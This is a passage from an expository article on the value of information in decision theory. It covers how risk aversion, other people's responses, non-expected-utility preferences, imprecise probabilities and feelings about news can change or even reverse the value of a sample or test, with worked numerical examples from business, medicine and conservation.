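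A firm that buys imperfect information may pay the fee and still suffer the worst loss, so the information may not work like insurance. Abbas and colleagues therefore find no general rule for how risk aversion affects the value of partial information. Suppose a project gains 200 with probability 0.6, loses 10 with probability 0.3 and loses 300 with probability 0.1. A study can reveal only whether the small loss will occur. The study is worth 3.00 to a risk-neutral firm, 3.45 to a firm with a risk tolerance of 400 and 3.15 to a more cautious firm with a risk tolerance of 200. All three would accept the project without the study. The most cautious firm would pay less than the moderately cautious one because the fee would hurt most on top of a loss of 300, which the study cannot help it avoid.

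Bakir (2015), in *Monotonicity of the Selling Price of Information with Risk Aversion*, extends the analysis to selling prices. Of two choosers who would reject the investment, the more cautious one again asks for less, provided that receiving the cash would not lead either of them to accept the investment. If it would, the order can reverse slightly. In Bakir's example, both selling prices are about 41 cents, and the more cautious chooser asks for about two hundredths of a cent more.

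Bakir concludes that, of two choosers who would accept the investment, the more cautious one always asks a higher price for the information, if losses are limited and risk aversion does not increase with wealth. The project just described is a counterexample. Exponential utility meets both conditions and makes the selling price equal to the buying price, yet the price falls from 3.45 to 3.15 as risk tolerance falls from 400 to 200. The proof assumes that replacing a multiplier with a larger one raises the product, but this is false when the other factor is negative, as it can be for outcomes in which an informed chooser would stay out. The conclusion is still correct for perfect information, by the insurance argument.

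The findings are compatible because they concern choosers who would act differently without information. Cabrales and colleagues exclude every investment that would be attractive without information, which leaves only choosers for whom caution lowers the buying price. In the launch example, firms with risk tolerances above 208 would launch without information, and those below it would stay out. The logarithmic firm of the previous section follows the same pattern, since it becomes less cautious as it grows richer. Its buying price rose with wealth while it would have stayed out, and fell once it would have launched.

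In *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference*, Delquié (2008) offers the broader explanation that information has the most value, in units of utility, when the chooser is indifferent between the options beforehand. A strong preference takes strong evidence to overturn. The result holds for any utility function under quite general conditions, and the buying price follows the same pattern under linear utility and, with a restriction, under exponential utility. However, the result describes a change in how strongly a given chooser prefers one option, and a change in risk aversion also alters how much each loss matters. In the project with three outcomes, the firm with a risk tolerance of 200 was much closer to indifference than the firm with 400, but its buying price was lower.

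### Diagnostic tests

In medicine, acting may be the safer option. In *Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests*, Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues (2020) consider a treatment that helps sick patients and harms healthy ones, but leaves treated healthy patients at least as well off as treated sick ones. Treatment narrows the gap between the good and bad outcomes, so more risk-averse patients accept it at a lower probability of disease. Bleichrodt and colleagues measure the value of a perfect test, which would show whether a patient needs treatment, by the amount of health the patient would give up to have it.

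Suppose a patient can expect 12 QALYs if healthy and 4 if sick. Treatment adds 4 QALYs for a sick patient and takes 2 from a healthy one, and the probability of disease is 0.2. With exponential utility over QALYs, the test is worth:

| Risk tolerance, in QALYs | Choice without the test | Value of the test | "Ex post" value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (risk-neutral) | No treatment | 0.80 | 0.80 |
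| 20 | No treatment | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| 7.3 | Indifferent | 1.45 | 1.65 |
| 3 | Treatment | 1.19 | 1.72 |
| 1 | Treatment | 0.36 | 2.02 |

Risk aversion makes a test more valuable to a patient who would otherwise go untreated, because detecting the disease improves that patient's worst outcome. A patient who would otherwise take the treatment gains only if the test shows that it is unnecessary. This improves the best outcome and widens the spread of outcomes, so the test is worth less to this patient if they are risk-averse.

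Earlier studies had found this rise and fall in special cases, and Bleichrodt and colleagues prove a general version for perfect tests. If one patient is more risk-averse than another, there is a single probability of disease below which the more risk-averse patient values the test more than the other does, and above which that patient values it less. If the probability in the example were 0.5, even a risk-neutral patient would take the treatment without the test, and the test's value would fall as risk aversion increased from zero.

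The last column of the table shows their second measure, which always rises with risk aversion. It averages the patient's gains and losses in certainty equivalent over the two test results, so removing risk counts as a benefit. By this measure, a test has value for a risk-averse patient even if no treatment exists. But this averaging treats the patient as risk-neutral about the test result, the same error that overvalued the market test at 47.2 instead of 41.6, so it gives a figure higher than a risk-averse patient should give up for the test. A patient may well value peace of mind, but that would have to enter the utility function as a separate benefit.

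### The chance that a measurement proves useless

A chooser may also dislike paying for a measurement that turns out to change nothing. Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond expected values*, raise this concern for conservation, where monitoring costs money and delay can cost a species. They propose four measures to report alongside EVSI:

1. The change in the expected payoff after a particular result.
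2. The value of that result, which is zero if the choice stays the same.
3. The standard deviation of that value over all possible results.
4. The probability that the value will be no higher than some minimum set by the chooser.

For the risk-neutral firm, the market test's two equally likely reports are worth 0 and 40, so the report's value has a standard deviation of 20 and a 0.5 probability of being zero.

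Their main example concerns a threatened frog species with 100 individuals at one site. Managers can move 50 of them to a new site, where there is a 50% chance that a disease is present. The total population would then be 135 if the new site is disease-free and 55 if it is not. A test detects the disease 73% of the time when it is present and gives a negative result 94% of the time when it is absent.

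Without the test, the expected population after moving the frogs is 95, so the managers would not move them. A negative result, which has a probability of 0.605, raises that expectation to 117.2, and the managers would then move the frogs. A positive result would not change their decision. The EVSI is 10.4 frogs, but the gain from testing has a standard deviation of 8.4 and a 39.5% chance of being zero. Akinlotan and colleagues suggest that this risk might deter a risk-averse manager from testing.

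The two kinds of caution concern different risks here. After a positive result the managers still have all 100 frogs, just as they would without the test. Only a false negative leaves them worse off. With probability 0.135 the disease is present and the test misses it, so the managers move the frogs and end up with 55. The standard deviation of 8.4 leaves out this uncertainty because the value of each result is already an average over the states that remain possible. Compared with leaving the frogs alone, the test leads to a gain of 35 with probability 0.47, a loss of 45 with probability 0.135 and no change otherwise. The standard deviation of that difference is about 27 frogs.

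Choosing the test that is most reliably useful can also lead to a worse choice. In the launch example, the one-sided test, whose only errors are favourable reports when demand is bad, has a 75% chance of changing nothing, compared with 50% for the 0.8 test. Yet it is worth more to the risk-neutral firm, 25 compared with 20. Perfect information has the same 50% chance of changing nothing as the 0.8 test, but the standard deviation of its value is 50, compared with 20 for the 0.8 test. A firm that only avoided spread would therefore choose the less accurate 0.8 test over perfect information.

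A sample that is very likely to be useful may still bring only a small benefit. In their other example, managers plan a trial release of captive-bred turtles to learn at what age to release a much larger group. The best trial has a 94% chance of improving the plan but raises expected survival by only 3%. The same trial is best by both EVSI and the new measures.

If the managers worry about wasting time or money, they can subtract the cost of the test from every outcome before applying the utility function. Suppose waiting for the frog test would mean five fewer frogs whatever the result. The managers would then compare a sure 100 frogs with a 0.395 chance of 95, a 0.47 chance of 130 and a 0.135 chance of 50. The useless result now counts as a loss of five frogs, and the false negative as a loss of fifty.

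## When more information can make the chooser worse off

A free sample cannot lower a chooser's expected utility if they can still do what they would have done without it. Chambers and Quiggin (2001), in *Information and the Risk-Averse Firm*, credit this guarantee to Blackwell's 1951 work. It rests on five assumptions:

1. There is a single chooser, and nobody else responds to the result.
2. Sampling leaves the options and payoffs as they were.
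3. The chooser maximises expected utility.
4. The chooser has one set of probabilities and revises it by Bayes' rule.
5. The chooser has no feelings about the news itself.

Ordinary risk aversion violates none of the five assumptions. When one of them fails, EVSI may be well defined but negative, or it may no longer have a single meaning.

### Other people's responses

Suppose the firm in the launch example has to publish its market test, and a favourable report will attract a rival that cuts the profit from good demand from 200 to 100. Launching after a favourable report is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. After an unfavourable report the firm stays out, so its expected payoff with testing is 30, compared with 50 from launching without a test.

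The test is therefore worth −20 to the firm. The EVSI formula would give +20 with the original payoffs, but the firm would no longer face those payoffs after a favourable report. The definition of EVSI still applies if the firm uses the payoffs it would actually face with and without the test. But the guarantee that EVSI is never negative fails, because the firm can no longer launch without a rival once the favourable report is out.

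Information can also destroy a chance to share risk. This is usually called the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), although *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005) credits Drèze with noticing it first. Suppose two people have logarithmic utility, and one will receive 150 and the other 50, with each equally likely to get the larger amount. If they agree in advance to pool their money, each has 100 for certain.

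If somebody publishes the result before the two people can agree to pool, the one due to get 150 will refuse. Before publication, each therefore faces an even chance of 150 or 50, which has a certainty equivalent of √(150 × 50), or about 86.6. Pooling would guarantee each of them 100, so each would pay up to 13.4 to delay the news until they had signed an agreement.

Partial information does less harm than full information. Suppose a public report identifies the lucky person correctly 80% of the time, and the two can trade at fair odds afterwards. The person named can swap their uncertain income for its expected value of 130, leaving the other with 70. This trade insures both against an error in the report, but it comes too late to insure them against which of them is named. Before the report, each is equally likely to be named, so each faces a prospect worth √(130 × 70), or about 95.4.

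By contrast, a private look at the result benefits the person who gets it. Someone who secretly knows the outcome will pool only if they are due to get 50, so they end up with 150 or 100, a prospect worth about 122.5. The other person's prospect falls to about 70.7. The advantage depends on secrecy, because if the other person suspected a look, they would refuse to pool, and each prospect would again be worth 86.6.

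Hatchondo quotes Marshall's conclusion that public news has no value if people can insure against it before it arrives, and does harm if they cannot. This applies when people only trade what they already have. Early news can also improve production, and Hirshleifer gave an example in which this benefit outweighs the harm. In the example above, publication would leave both people better off if knowing the result early let each increase their own amount by more than about 15.5%.

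*The Two Faces of Information* describes a similar balance, in which public news helps people adjust to shocks by themselves but makes it harder to trade risk with others. Under some conditions, free and precise news is socially undesirable. In Hatchondo's model, people with little money infer that many others are also short of money, so they read a low share price as a bargain and keep shares that they would do better to sell to richer people. More precise information reduces this disagreement about what the shares are worth, which can restore more risk-sharing than the Hirshleifer effect removes.

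Evidence from real markets is indirect. Hatchondo cites a study by Banerjee and Seccia that found unusually heavy trading in interest-rate futures on the day before scheduled meetings of the US Federal Reserve, but no such rise before two surprise rate cuts in 2001. Some people may have lost the chance to hedge against those cuts, but only if part of the usual trading before meetings is hedging rather than speculation.

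### Why investors may prefer a less informed market

Information also affects prices. *Bayesian Resolution of an Information Paradox in the Theory of Investment* (*Decision Analysis*, 2026) considers investors who are about to buy a risky asset at a rational market price. They expect more utility when the payoff has a higher variance, because the lower price more than makes up for the added risk. Better information tends to reduce the variance, so these buyers can prefer a less informed market.

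For example, suppose each buyer has exponential utility with a risk tolerance of 100, and a share's payoff is normally distributed with a variance of 400. For each buyer to want exactly one share, the price must be 400/100 = 4 below the mean payoff. The risk of one share lowers the buyer's certainty equivalent by half as much, 400/(2 × 100) = 2, so the buyer gains 4 − 2 = 2. If a public report cuts the variance to 200 before trading, the discount falls to 2, and sellers receive a higher price on average. The risk now lowers the buyer's certainty equivalent by 1, so the buyer gains only 1.

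The mean payoff cancels out of this calculation, as *Investors Want Both More Risk and More Information* also notes. That paper separates payoff risk, which remains even when investors know the odds, from parameter risk, which comes from not knowing the odds. The distinction limits the paradox, since investors who know too little will buy at bad prices and lose money. The 2026 paper's "ideal investment" is a bet on a fair coin, where the odds are known exactly and the outcome is as uncertain as possible.

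As with the published market test, the value of the report is the buyer's expected payoff with it minus the expected payoff without it. This value can be negative because the report changes the price, and therefore the payoff.

### Preferences outside expected utility

More information can make even a single chooser whose options stay the same worse off if they do not maximise expected utility. *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) shows this for choosers who violate the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the alternative in both cases is the same third lottery.

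Many people break the axiom in choices like those Allais devised. They prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair with a 25% chance of getting to play, and nothing otherwise.

Now suppose such a person faces the second pair and can first learn, for free, whether they will get to play. Without the news, they choose the 20% chance of $4,000. With it, they would take the sure $3,000 if they get to play, so hearing the news gives them a 25% chance of $3,000. They like that less, so they refuse the news. Wakker argues that every violation of independence leads to some choice of this kind. Given his other axioms, a chooser who never refuses free information must therefore maximise expected utility.

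Rank-dependent utility, one of the main alternatives to expected utility, puts a price on the refusal. It replaces probabilities with decision weights. For a single prize and nothing otherwise, a common formula for the weight is

π(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.61 and utility linear in money, the four prospects have these values:

| Prospect | Weight on the prize | Value |
|---|---|---|
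| $3,000 for certain | 1 | $3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.607 | $2,430 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.291 | $872 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.261 | $1,043 |

The free news lowers the value of the person's position from $1,043 to $872, so the news is worth −$171. The definition of the expected value of sample information still works, as long as we calculate the value "with the sample" from the option the person will actually choose after hearing the news.

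Wakker assumes only that the person can foresee that later choice and cannot prevent it, not that they approve of it. If they could bind themselves to take the gamble, they could hear the news and still have a position worth $1,043. The news would then be worth zero. Irving LaValle therefore recommended, in a set of replies to Wakker, that choosers who violate independence compare complete plans in advance instead of working backwards from the last decision. He warned that this is a heavy burden, because such choosers cannot summarise a later part of a decision tree by its certainty equivalent, so in principle they have to plan for everything in the future that matters to them.

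Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, pointed out that people who violate independence need not refuse all information. In Wakker's argument, a single chance event decides whether either lottery is played. Suppose instead that each lottery has its own separate draw, with a 25% chance of being played. Someone who hears both results before choosing can pick a lottery that is still open, if there is one. By the formula above, this raises the value of their position from $1,043 to about $1,340.

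Wakker hoped the result would support independence as a rule of rational choice, on the view that nobody should object to free information. Someone who finds Allais's pattern reasonable can reply that refusing the news is a reasonable consequence of it. Wakker conceded that the argument may look circular, because a defender of independence can explain away any violation by saying that the news must have changed something else.

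Smith (2023), in *Considering Risk Aversion in Economic Evaluation*, applies decision weights to medical decisions. In one example, surgery has an expected net benefit of 13,795, compared with 11,370 for treatment with drugs. With weighted probabilities the figures are 9,203 and 9,282, so the preferred treatment switches to drugs. Smith then defines a rank-dependent value of perfect information:

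Σ_s p(s) max_j NB(j, s) − max_j Σ_s π(p(s)) NB(j, s),

where NB(j, s) is the net benefit of treatment j in state s.

Only the second term uses the weights, so the formula compares an informed chooser who uses ordinary probabilities with an uninformed one who does not. In the surgery example, this makes the value of perfect information 4,513 higher than the ordinary EVPI, because the second term falls from 13,795 to 9,282. If an analyst extended the formula to samples in the same way, even a sample that carried no information would have a value of 4,513. The difference therefore no longer measures what the information adds. It would do so again if both terms used the same weights, but more information could still make the chooser worse off.

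### Misjudged and imprecise probabilities

A chooser who maximises expected utility can still lose by misjudging how reliable the evidence is. Suppose the firm believes its market test is right 80% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. It will stay out after an unfavourable report, although launching would still be worth 20 on average. Such reports arrive half the time, so the free test lowers the firm's true expected payoff by 10, while the firm calculates an EVSI of +20. The guarantee that EVSI is never negative holds for the probabilities the firm believes, which here differ from the true ones.

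Other choosers know that they cannot settle on one probability and may work with a range instead. A sample can widen that range, an effect statisticians call dilation. Suppose the firm is sure that the probability of good demand is 0.5, but knows only that its test is right with a probability r between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of good demand is then r after a favourable report and 1 − r after an unfavourable one, so either report turns a precise 0.5 into a range from 0.1 to 0.9.

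Suppose also that the firm judges each option by its lowest expected payoff over the range, a rule called Γ-maximin. Before the test, launching is worth 50. After either report, the lowest expected payoff from launching is 0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 100 = −70, so the firm stays out. If it foresees this, it should avoid the test even if it is free, because it can expect 50 without the test and 0 with it.

The result changes if the firm chooses a complete plan before the report arrives. Launching regardless of the report has an expected payoff of 50 for every possible r. If the firm launches only after a favourable report, its expected payoff can be as low as −35, depending on r. The firm would therefore plan to ignore the test, so the test would be worth zero.

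*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* proves in general that, under Γ-maximin, the value of information is never negative if the chooser compares plans in advance and may choose one that ignores the result. If the chooser has to act on the result, the value can be negative, and the paper gives an example in which it is −1/2. It relates this example to a finding by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele that such choosers may pay to avoid free evidence when they decide in stages.

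The paper proposes reporting two quantities. The first is the value of the information under a stated rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities, such as Γ-maximin. The second is the range of the ordinary EVSI over every set of probabilities that the evidence allows. For the firm's test, the first quantity is 0 if the firm compares plans in advance. The ordinary EVSI runs from 0, when r is near a half, to 35, when r is 0.9 or 0.1, because a test known to be wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one that is right 90% of the time.

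The value of perfect information under Γ-maximin can lie outside the range of ordinary EVPIs given by the probabilities the chooser considers possible. Suppose one option pays 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, the other pays the reverse, and the chooser knows nothing about the probabilities. Either option could have an expected payoff as low as −1, while perfect information guarantees 1, so it is worth 2 under Γ-maximin. The ordinary EVPI is never more than 1, whatever the probabilities. If the chooser can toss a coin between the options, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0, the Γ-maximin value falls to 1 and is back within the range.

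In the paper's main example, a choice between two ways of managing the side effects of chemotherapy, a standard analysis gives an EVPI of £329 per patient. The evidence allows different assumptions about the treatment's effect, patients' initial risk and death rates in hospital. Across these assumptions and mixtures of them, the EVPI ranges from £84 to £514, and the better treatment also changes. If research is worthwhile only above £250 per patient, the standard estimate is above the threshold, but the range includes values on both sides of it, so the answer depends on the assumptions. Thresholds of £50 and £800 lie outside the range, so each gives the same answer under all the assumptions.

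When probabilities are imprecise, EVSI has no single value until we specify the chooser's decision rule and whether they can commit to a plan. The guarantee that EVSI is never negative also depends on these two things.

### Feelings about the news

Some people refuse information that looks useful. Hatchondo cites a survey of relatives of people with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, in which 57% declined a free test for a mutation in the BRCA1 gene, and reports similar behaviour among people offered a free test for Huntington's disease. One reason people gave for declining the BRCA1 test was that they might lose their health insurance. Losing insurance is a practical consequence that takes away an option, so the 57% figure does not measure fear of the news alone.

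David Kelsey, also replying to Wakker, described a person who may carry a gene that will kill them at around the age of 40. A test would tell them for certain, but the result would not change anything they could do. They might decline the test because they do not want to spend their remaining years knowing, and Kelsey doubted that this is irrational. Wakker answered that the person's utilities after the news seem to differ from those before it, and that such feelings should be modelled as part of the outcome.

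If we follow Wakker's advice, we can work out when dread makes a test harmful. Suppose a person has an even chance of carrying the gene. They lose 0.05 of a QALY a year from living in doubt, 0.3 from knowing that they carry it, and nothing from knowing that they do not. Testing raises the expected loss from 0.05 to 0.15 a year, so over ten years the test is worth −1 QALY.

If the dread were proportional to the probability of carrying the gene, doubt would take away 0.15 of a QALY a year, and the test would make no difference on average because the expected posterior probability equals the prior. The test does harm only if being certain of carrying the gene is more than twice as bad as an even chance of it. Even then, a practical benefit can outweigh the harm. If early treatment would give carriers 3 more QALYs, the test would be worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 of a QALY.

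Investors may have a reason other than dread to avoid financial news. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, starts from experimental evidence that people are more averse to a risk when they learn its outcome gradually. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of $4,000 is worth $1,043 to a person who hears only the final result. If they first learn whether they have passed a stage with a 25% chance of success, and apply the weights to each stage separately, the same chance is worth 0.291 × $2,430, or about $706. An investor with such preferences would rather not look at share prices before the day of the sale, unless looking could improve a decision.

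In all these cases, the definition of EVSI still works if the payoffs include the effect of hearing each result. An EVSI that leaves out feelings is still never negative, but it measures only the practical benefit. Refusing a test therefore departs from the standard model but doesn't necessarily lower well-being. It does if the person overestimates how bad the news would feel, or misses a treatment worth more to them than peace of mind. The survey recorded who declined and why, but finding out whether they were better off would require following both people who took the test and people who declined.
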